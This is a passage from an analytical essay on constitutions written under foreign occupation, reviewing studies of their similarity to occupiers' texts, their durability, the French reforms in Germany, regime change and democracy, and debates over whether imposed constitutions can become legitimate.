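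These averages cannot be ordinary phi scores. If two constitutions are each the opposite of a third, they must resemble each other, so the texts in a large group cannot all be very unlike one another. Among 565 texts, the average score could not fall below −1/564, or about −0.002. The scores were presumably adjusted, so the gaps and rankings are safer to rely on than the levels.

Of the 63 constitutions in force in or before 1946, the Meiji constitution was the most similar to the new Japanese constitution that replaced it, and the American constitution ranked sixth. In similarity to Iraq's 2005 constitution, the American one ranked 176th out of 191.

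*Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (2008), by the same three scholars, uses a simpler measure, the share of 112 constitutional topics that two constitutions either both address or both ignore. The constitutions of occupied countries matched those of their occupiers on 75 per cent of topics on average, compared with 70 per cent for other pairs. They matched their own countries' previous constitutions on 80 per cent, almost the same as the 81 per cent for constitutional replacements in general. On this measure the Meiji constitution was only the eighth most similar to Japan's new text, so its first place in the other ranking depends on how similarity is measured.

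This is good evidence that occupiers rarely give a country a copy of their own constitution. It also suggests that local traditions survive an occupation better than one might expect, though two constitutions can cover the same topics and make different choices. For example, the Meiji constitution gave sovereignty to the emperor, while its successor gave it to the people.

The similarity scores are much weaker evidence about whose interests the constitutions served. The American interest in Cuba was most obvious in the Platt Amendment's terms on naval bases, debt and intervention, which a comparison of rights would miss. Cuba's 1901 constitution would therefore get about the same score with or without the amendment.

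An occupier can also serve itself with a clause that its own constitution lacks, as the United States did with Japan's article 9. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton accept this and suggest that an occupier may do best to insist on a few important provisions, since a wholesale transplant is unlikely to survive. One of their examples is Haiti's constitution of 1918, written under American occupation, which made it easier for foreigners to own land when American investors hoped to start plantations. Franklin Roosevelt allegedly boasted of writing it, though a historian of the occupation mainly credits State Department lawyers. The text was not yet in their data, so the averages exclude one of the clearest cases of a self-serving clause.

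Their example from Iraq is less convincing. They think the rules for approving treaties made oil agreements with the United States easier, but the Americans had wanted central control of the oil industry and did not get it.

Conversely, a borrowed provision may not benefit the occupier, as a guarantee of free speech that resembles the American one brings the United States no obvious benefit. The American constitution is also an odd one to compare modern texts with, because it is old and lacks the social and economic rights that most recent constitutions include. It ranks low in similarity to Iraq's constitution, perhaps only because Iraqis wrote theirs in 2005. Of the 20 constitutions most similar to Iraq's, 14 came from Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia.

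### How long they last

Elkins and colleagues estimate the life expectancy of an occupation constitution at about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. In the shorter essay, they add that the 13-year figure falls to five, excluding the years when the occupier was still there to protect the text. They also report that half of the constitutions that outlast the occupation are replaced within two years.

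That last figure is hard to reproduce from their own list. The list shows how long 26 constitutions lasted after the occupation ended, and only eight of them lasted two years or less. Of the 15 written while the occupier was present, six lasted two years or less. One of the eight, Iraq's 2005 constitution, was still in force when the data ended.

Iraq's constitution has lasted more than 20 years, longer than the average constitution. Afghanistan's, which Afghans adopted under American occupation in January 2004, lasted until August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul as American troops were leaving. Its collapse is what the theory of self-enforcement predicts for a constitution that depended on foreign protection.

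The constitutions that lasted longest have little in common. Nine of the 42 lasted 30 years or more, and of those nine, only Japan's was drafted by an occupier's own officials. People who had fought the occupiers wrote or restored the constitutions of Mexico in 1867, Turkey in 1924 and Albania in 1946. Hungary's constitution of 1949 and Poland's of 1952 lasted until Communist rule collapsed, and Soviet troops were stationed in both countries for most of that time. A constitution can therefore last because citizens accept it or because they have no chance to get rid of it.

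A constitution's short life is also hard to interpret, because occupied countries differ from others in ways unrelated to who wrote the text. Many had just lost a war, and Elkins and colleagues estimate that defeat raises the chance of a new constitution by about 50 per cent, whether or not an occupation follows. They also find that constitutions tend to be shorter-lived in ethnically divided countries, and Afghanistan alone accounts for seven of the 42 constitutions. They say that the general pattern holds in fuller statistical models, which makes it more credible. But nobody can observe the constitution that the same country would have written by itself at the same moment, which would be the ideal comparison.

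The exclusion of United Nations administrations also matters, because UN officials have less reason than an occupying government to want military bases or favourable terms for investors. Defenders of outside help would therefore especially want to know how UN-supervised constitutions turned out. Cambodia's constitution of 1993 and East Timor's of 2002 are both still in force, though Cambodia's has not prevented one party from taking full control.

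On balance, the dataset suggests that constitutions written around the time of an occupation tend to be fragile, but it cannot show that foreign authorship causes the fragility.

### French reforms in Germany

The best statistical evidence in favour of reforms imposed by outsiders comes from an occupation in Germany that changed ordinary laws more than constitutions. In the late eighteenth century, guilds controlled most trades in German towns. Nobles and clergy often paid no taxes and had their own courts. In Cologne and Aachen, guild restrictions held back new machines for spinning and weaving. The people who benefited from the old rules held most of the political power and had little reason to change them.

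French armies controlled the Rhineland by 1795 and abolished its guilds and feudal dues over the next few years. Napoleon later took over or created several other German states and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) used these events in *The Consequences of Radical Reform* to study what happens when outsiders impose reform.

They compared 19 German territories. The French had ruled eight of them, for periods from three years in Hanover to 19 in the Rhineland and the Palatinate. For each territory they dated four reforms: a civil code, the end of serfdom, the conversion of feudal landholding into ordinary property, and the abolition of guilds. Their index of reform is the average number of years that the four had been in force. In Brunswick by 1850, for example, the reforms had been in force for six, 26, 25 and seven years,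 which gives an index of 16.

The study measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the river Elbe, this share was about 8 per cent in 1750, both in the territories the French would later rule and in the others. By 1900 it was 44 per cent in the territories the French had ruled and 36 per cent in the others. In the main estimate, 19 years of French rule was associated with an urban share 12 percentage points higher by 1900.

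That gap might have other causes, since a ruler may choose to reform because the local economy is already promising. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used the length of French rule to predict how much each territory would reform, and related only the predicted part to urban growth. This method works if French rule affected growth only through the reforms, and if the French did not pick places that would have grown anyway. They argue that the French advanced for defensive and ideological reasons, and that nobody in the 1790s could have foreseen which regions would industrialise. Each additional year on the index was associated with an urban share of the population about 0.3 percentage points higher.

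With so few territories, the estimates are imprecise, and the benefits are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The researchers are more confident that the reforms did no lasting economic harm. They also point out that the French plundered the country, so a long-run gain would not mean that the occupation was good for the people who lived through it.

The French, too, had interests of their own. They wanted friendly states between themselves and their enemies, and abolishing the old elites' privileges made conquered areas easier to control. This happened to suit Germans whom the guilds and nobles had shut out. An outsider may therefore be able to remove local privileges without being impartial, if the privileged are also its opponents. MacArthur had a similar reason to take power from the men around the Japanese emperor.

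Events after Napoleon's defeat in 1815 fit the theory of self-enforcement. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the reforms. Most of the Rhineland went to Prussia, but a new local elite had emerged under the French laws and fought successfully to keep them.

### The dispute over the dates

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject almost all of this. They drop serfdom from the index because it had practically disappeared from western Germany before the French came, and they change 31 of the 57 remaining dates. For instance, Acemoglu and colleagues had treated Westphalia as having no civil code between 1815 and 1900. Kopsidis and Bromley reply that Prussia, which took over the territory, never restored the old legal order. They also argue that several southern states achieved much the same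 result through new constitutions around 1820.

The changes nearly remove the difference between the territories that the French ruled and the rest.

| Average reform index in 1850 | Original dates | Revised dates |
|---|---|---|
| Under French rule | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Not under French rule, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Not under French rule, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

They also find that longer French rule did not consistently bring more reform, even with the original dates. Territories that the French had ruled for three or six years built up years of reform slightly more slowly than territories they had never ruled. Only the two ruled for 19 years, the Rhineland and the Palatinate, did so faster. The statistical case therefore depends heavily on these two territories, which bordered France and each other.

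Kopsidis and Bromley think coal explains German industrialisation much better than the French reforms do. Mining expanded after 1840, once new techniques let miners reach deeper seams, and industry grew up where the coal was. They also doubt that Napoleon was much of a reformer. In his German satellite states, nobles could redefine their feudal rights as private property, and some of these rights survived until the revolution of 1848.

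Kopsidis and Bromley's criticism of the dates is serious, but it does not settle the matter. Some of their changes to the dates depend on a legal judgement about what counts as equivalent to a civil code, rather than on correcting factual errors. Prussia's major reform edict of October 1807 also came three months after Napoleon had forced it to accept a humiliating peace. If French pressure helped bring about reform in places the French did not rule, similar reform dates inside and outside French-ruled areas would not show that the French had no effect. Kopsidis and Bromley answer that many German reforms had begun before the Revolution and that some went further than Napoleon's.

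Kopsidis and Bromley's own statistical model explains the growth of towns partly by the decline of farm employment, which is a problem because urbanisation is largely the movement of people from farms to towns. Acemoglu and colleagues had already repeated their analysis without the Ruhr, the main coal-mining area, and obtained similar though less precise estimates. Kopsidis and Bromley also say that only 5 per cent of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, but the population figures they print imply about 14 per cent.

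The claim that French reforms made Germany richer is therefore doubtful, but the evidence that outsiders can abolish a local privilege is stronger. Even with the revised dates, the Rhineland and the Palatinate lost their guilds in 1795, twelve years before any of the other territories, and had the highest reform index in 1850. However, Kopsidis and Bromley think those guilds were already weak.

### Overthrowing governments to make democracies

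A third group of studies examines whether a country becomes more democratic after a foreign power removes its leader. This question is broader than constitution-writing, because many interveners replace the ruler but leave the institutions alone. Downes and Monten's *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) covers 70 such cases from the twentieth century, drawn from a list of 107 going back to 1816. That list is separate from the list of occupations, which also has 107 cases.

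According to Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, Downes and Monten separated interveners who only installed a new leader from those who also tried to build democratic institutions, for example by sponsoring elections. Installing a leader did little for democracy, even if the intervener was a democracy. Building institutions seemed to help when Downes and Monten compared these countries with all others. But interveners might have chosen easier or harder countries to work in, so they then compared each case with countries that had similar domestic conditions and no intervention. The apparent benefit became much less certain, because a result that strong could arise by chance up to one time in ten, and researchers usually want no more than one in twenty.

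Downes and Monten conclude that institution-building rarely succeeds unless the country is already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government. Japan and West Germany largely met these conditions in 1945, but Iraq did not in 2003. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center at Harvard, they point out that poor and weak states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

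One explanation for the poor record is the intervener's self-interest. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011), Downes wrote that "installing pliable dictators is in the intervener's interest" and that many of the countries lacked the preconditions for democracy. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs had argued that even democracies prefer a friendly dictator abroad to an elected government they cannot predict. Peceny notes that various democracies did try to build democratic institutions, which counts against a strong version of this argument. Self-interest also does not explain why so many of these attempts failed, though it may explain why many interveners never made one.

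Peceny objects mainly to the choice of cases. Downes and Monten include only interventions that removed a leader by force or threat. This leaves out Dayton, the UN peacekeeping missions from which several consolidated democracies emerged, and American pressure on allied governments in El Salvador and the Philippines. Including these might make outsiders look more successful, but Peceny concedes that a fair list would also need the attempts that failed to remove anyone, which could cancel out the improvement. The omission of Dayton is especially unfortunate for the study of constitutions, because outsiders there wrote a whole system of government without overthrowing any of the leaders who signed it.

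*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023), a later study of two centuries of regime change, is more pessimistic. It finds that regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. Regime change also does not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervener and the target, so interveners often do not get what they wanted for themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the outcome depends on the intervener's aims. Economist Writing Every Day's *Liberal Democratic Institutions Generally Improve After US Military Intervention (Post-Cold War)* describes a study of five Latin American countries where the CIA sponsored a change of government during the Cold War. Democracy declined sharply in these countries and incomes fell moderately. The blog also finds that scores on a standard index of liberal democracy mostly rose in seven countries where American forces have intervened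 openly since 1990. The contrast is suggestive because the United States mainly wanted reliable anti-communist allies during the Cold War, while in several of the later cases it at least said it wanted elections. But seven countries is a very small sample, and the blog's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of intervention from the spread of democracy in the 1990s to many countries where nobody had intervened.

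## Whether people can make a constitution written by outsiders their own

How long a constitution lasts does not settle whether the people living under it have good reason to obey it. *Two concepts of constitutional legitimacy* (Harel and Shinar, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy". A constitution is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe that it binds them, and in the normative sense if they have a moral reason to obey it.

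Arato's *Interim Imposition* (2004) opens by quoting a prediction MacArthur made about Japan. On 29 January 1946, an Allied official recorded him as saying that a constitution "forced upon the Japanese by bayonet" would last only as long as the bayonets. Five days later, MacArthur gave Whitney the instructions for the American draft. His prediction was wrong, but some constitutional theorists argue that a people has no duty to a constitution it did not give itself, however well the text works. This claim is normative, so Japan's experience cannot refute it as easily.

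### The case for authorship

Preuss (2006), a German constitutional lawyer, asks in *Perspectives on Post-Conflict Constitutionalism* whether anyone can impose freedom. A foreign army liberates people when it removes a ruler they already regard as an obstacle to freedom. A constitution is different because it also restrains the people themselves, for instance by stopping a majority from silencing a minority. Preuss argues that such restraints make people freer only if they impose them on themselves, and are a form of subjection if a foreign power does so. On this view, an outsider may help to overthrow a tyrant but should not supply the constitution that follows.

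Preuss then turns to West Germany, which fits this argument badly. The Allies started the process and the German people never voted on the Basic Law, yet the great majority of Germans regard it as perfectly legitimate. In 1990 only politically marginal groups wanted the people to use their power to make a new constitution. Preuss concludes that less of the Basic Law's legitimacy came from the procedure than the theory predicts.

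Preuss still thinks procedure matters. If the Allies had insisted on an elected constituent assembly in 1948, Germans might have resented the result even if they liked its contents. The election would have required the voters of three occupation zones to act as a separate people, although an elected assembly would normally look more democratic than a council of state delegates. The Americans assumed that a group becomes a nation by adopting a constitution together, while the minister-presidents believed that a German nation already existed and that part of it lived under Soviet rule.

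The authorship view faces a general difficulty, because a vote cannot decide who the people are until somebody has decided who may vote. *Avoidance of Constitutional Imposition and Democratic Constituent Power in Divided, Conflict-Ridden Societies* (Stratilatis, 2018) quotes the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl's answer that somebody always has to speak first on behalf of a "we" that does not yet exist. On his account, this claim to speak for a people succeeds only if those it addresses later see themselves as that group and use the powers the constitution gives them. If Lindahl is right, even a constitution written at home becomes the people's own work partly in retrospect, and it is hard to see why a foreign one could never become theirs over time.

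### Imposition by a country's own rulers

Very few constitutions would pass a strict test of authorship. Stratilatis cites Chile's 1980 constitution and Turkey's 1982 constitution, which military rulers imposed on people who had little chance to refuse. The American framers wrote in the name of "the People" when enslaved people and almost all women had no vote. Law argues that constitution-making always involves losers and some coercion, so dividing constitutions into imposed and unimposed ones explains nothing.

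Foreign influence is also common where no foreign army is present. *Transnational Constitutions*, a statistical study of rights in 180 countries between 1948 and 2001, finds that countries follow the choices of their former colonisers and aid donors, most strongly in their first constitution. Some of this is probably learning rather than pressure. Some countries have even invited outside control. *Constitutions Imposed with Consent?*, a 2018 chapter by Richard Albert, describes constitutions that outsiders amend, adjudicate or interpret with local agreement. In one of his examples, Canadian politicians asked in the early 1930s that the British Parliament keep the power to amend Canada's constitution, which it held until 1982.

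Law is right that there is no clear line between foreign and domestic imposition, but the differences still matter. Domestic rulers, unlike foreign officials, usually have to live under the rules they write, and their opponents may eventually vote them out or overthrow them. But a dictator may stay much longer than an occupier. Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile for more than nine years after imposing his constitution, while the entire American occupation of Japan lasted less than seven. The drafters' nationality is therefore a weaker guide to a constitution's legitimacy than how many people had a say in it and how soon they could change it.

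### Acceptance and resignation

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought a constitution's authority depends on how people treat it now. *Constitutional Acceptance in a Polarized Era* (Shanor 2026) explains his argument, which builds on the work of the legal philosophers Hans Kelsen and H. L. A. Hart. A parking fine is valid because a city rule authorises it. A state law authorises the city rule, and the constitution authorises the state law. No further law authorises the constitution, which is the highest law only because people accept it as the highest law. On this account, foreign authorship matters only if it makes people less willing to accept the text.

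Hart believed only officials need to accept a legal system's basic rules. Schauer and Larry Alexander thought citizens must accept them too, though indirectly, by assuming that judges and other officials are following the rules in good faith. Schauer also pointed out that people can accept only part of a document, or accept unwritten rules alongside it. Japan seems to be an example, since most voters support both the armed forces and a constitution that bans them.

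Schauer explains how a constitution written by foreigners can become fully valid law, but he does not show that anyone ought to accept it, because people can also accept an unjust constitution. Harel and Shinar offer a possible reason. They distinguish constitutions whose claim to authority rests on representing the people from those whose claim rests on having just or useful contents. They put the Basic Law in the second group, at least in 1949, when Germans had reason to want rules better than the values many of them had recently held. They suggest that people may absorb a constitution's values over time until it does represent them.

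Harel and Shinar also put Bosnia's constitution in the second group. This is less convincing, because the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that the constitution's main electoral rules discriminate. Bosnians who object to those rules object to what the constitution says as well as to who wrote it.

The hardest problem for the acceptance view is distinguishing acceptance from resignation. In contract law, if someone signs a contract in your name without permission, you can adopt it afterwards, but as a rule only if you know its terms and are free to reject it. People under a foreign-made constitution may know its terms but have no practical way to reject it.

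If amending a constitution requires the support of two-thirds of voters, the text stays the same whether 60 per cent or only 10 per cent want a change. In Bosnia, three delegates from one people can block an amendment, so the constitution's survival is very weak evidence that most citizens accept it. The argument of Elkins and colleagues about outside enforcement implies that quiet after foreign troops leave may also be partly habit.

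What people do when they have a choice is better evidence of whether they have made a constitution their own. They may cite it against their own government, or ignore politicians who campaign freely to replace it. Germans did both, and few of them wanted a new constitution in 1990, when they had a legal way to adopt one.

Even when voters have a real choice, keeping a constitution does not necessarily mean they regard it as their own. In 2020 more than three-quarters of Chilean voters chose to replace the constitution that dated from Pinochet's rule, although later governments had amended it heavily. Voters then rejected one replacement in 2022 and another in 2023, but this shows only that they preferred the old text to those two drafts.

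### How far outsiders may go

Acceptance comes later, so outsiders cannot use it as a guide while a constitution is being written. Dann and Al-Ali (2006), in *The Internationalized Pouvoir Constituant*, try to provide guidance by grading outside influence. (*Pouvoir constituant* is the French term for a people's power to make its constitution.) Influence is marginal if a country asks for advice and keeps control, as South Africa did in the 1990s. It is partial if locals write and adopt the text but outsiders direct some of the procedure or contents, as in Iraq. It is total if outsiders take over the process, as in Bosnia.

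Calling Bosnia a case of total outside influence understates what the wartime leaders got for themselves at Dayton. Bosnia is classified this way largely because ordinary Bosnians were excluded, and their own leaders were partly responsible for that.

East Timor is the most useful of their cases for the argument about self-interest. The United Nations governed the territory after Indonesian rule ended in 1999. In 2001 it set the rules for an elected assembly of 88 members, 60 of whom had to approve the constitution, and let the assembly decide the contents. It designed these rules to stop the largest party, Fretilin, from dominating the assembly, but Fretilin won 55 seats and dominated it. The assembly later turned itself into the country's first parliament without a new election, much as Elster's account of self-interested framers would predict.

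Dann and Al-Ali know of no complaint that the UN skewed the contents of East Timor's constitution, and infer that international bodies behave more impartially than single governments. One case is weak evidence for this. Dann and Al-Ali also accept that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank may favour their members' economic interests. The case also suggests that when outsiders show restraint, the strongest local party may gain more than the public does.

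International officials often say that local people must have "ownership" of a new constitution. In his 2004 book *You, the People*, the international lawyer Simon Chesterman complained that the word seldom meant control and often not even a direct say in political decisions. He thought local control should be the goal of an international administration but could not be its method, because a country able to govern itself would not need one. This is a fair defence of foreigners running a police force for a year or two, but a weaker defence of their writing a permanent constitution, since interim rules can usually serve until local people can write their own.

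Dann and Al-Ali recommend that outsiders work through international bodies, advise all sides openly, and never impose particular provisions. They would allow outsiders to push for including more groups in the process. These rules are a sensible way to limit foreign self-interest, but following them strictly would also have prevented the Americans from insisting on equality for women in Japan.

### Equality against self-rule

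Feldman describes a newer kind of imposition, in which outsiders let local people write the constitution but insist on certain rights. In *Imposed Constitutions and Established Religion*, Feldman (2006) sees a conflict between equality and self-rule in this approach, because a majority with the vote may want to keep others in a lesser position and may resent foreigners who object. According to Tecimer, Feldman found, for example, that many Islamic democrats accept formal equality for women but want Islamic law to govern marriage and inheritance. Their reply to critics is that the citizens have chosen this.

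Feldman doubts that foreign insistence on equality achieves much. Outside pressure is temporary, and people may come to see equality as a formality that foreigners demanded. Pressure can also backfire. When an American official announced that Iraq's constitution would not be Islamic, the announcement strengthened the politicians who wanted it to be more Islamic. Human rights lawyers hope to get governments to commit to rights and then hold them to those commitments, which works only if local courts are willing to confront the government. Feldman expects equality to advance when local elites find it useful.

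This argument is mainly about what will last. A woman whom the law treats unequally can accept all of it and still deny that her country's leaders had any right to decide for her. In *Piercing the Veil* (2003), the law professor Madhavi Sunder argued that women in Muslim communities were already demanding equality within their religion, so leaders who dismissed equality as foreign did not speak for everyone. According to Dann and Al-Ali's summary of a later article, she thought western governments had a responsibility to support local people who wanted equality, and should not let traditionalist elites settle the constitution.

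If only men write a country's constitution, the women who live under it have no more part in writing it than they would in writing a foreign text. The authorship view then gives them no reason to prefer the local version, and they may have good reason to prefer what the foreign one contains. This argument seems right, and it applies equally to minorities. It is weaker where the group had a real say. For example, women voted in Iraq's 2005 elections, and some women in the Shia Islamist parties supported religious family law.

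However, outsiders are unreliable allies. The Americans in Tokyo let the Japanese government remove most of the protection their draft had given to foreigners, and the Dayton text excluded Jews and Roma from the presidency. Dann and Al-Ali report that the United States had an article removed from Iraq's draft constitution. The article would have guaranteed everyone the rights in the human rights treaties Iraq had ratified, and they say the United States wanted to prevent Iraqis from suing American troops in Iraqi courts. They rely on what participants knew, so the motive is less certain than the removal. The removal angered the Iraqis whom Sunder wanted the West to support. Governments may also take up women's rights for their own reasons. *Liberal Internationalism, Feminism, and the Suppression of Critique* (2005) examines how the Bush administration invoked women's rights in connection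 with its intervention in Afghanistan.

The political theorist Hans Agné, whose view Stratilatis summarises, would allow foreigners to help found a state if their sole purpose is to give as much autonomy as possible to as many people as possible. Hardly any government would have only that purpose. MacArthur, for example, also wanted to protect the emperor.

Judging a clause is more practical than judging the motive behind it. A foreign-made clause that gives excluded people the right to vote or stand for office increases the number of citizens who can later revise the whole constitution. Someone who believes that only a people can give itself a constitution therefore has a reason to welcome such a clause. That reason does not apply to a clause that settles a policy in the outsider's favour, such as Cuba's grant of naval bases.

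People may have good reasons to accept a constitution but lack the power to keep it. Feldman notes that Iranian women kept the vote after the 1979 revolution because they had been important to its success. Afghanistan's constitution of January 2004 promised equality for women, and Sunder (2004) reported in *The New Afghan Constitution* that the American ambassador called it "one of the most enlightened Constitutions in the Islamic world". After the Taliban returned to power, they barred girls from most secondary schools.
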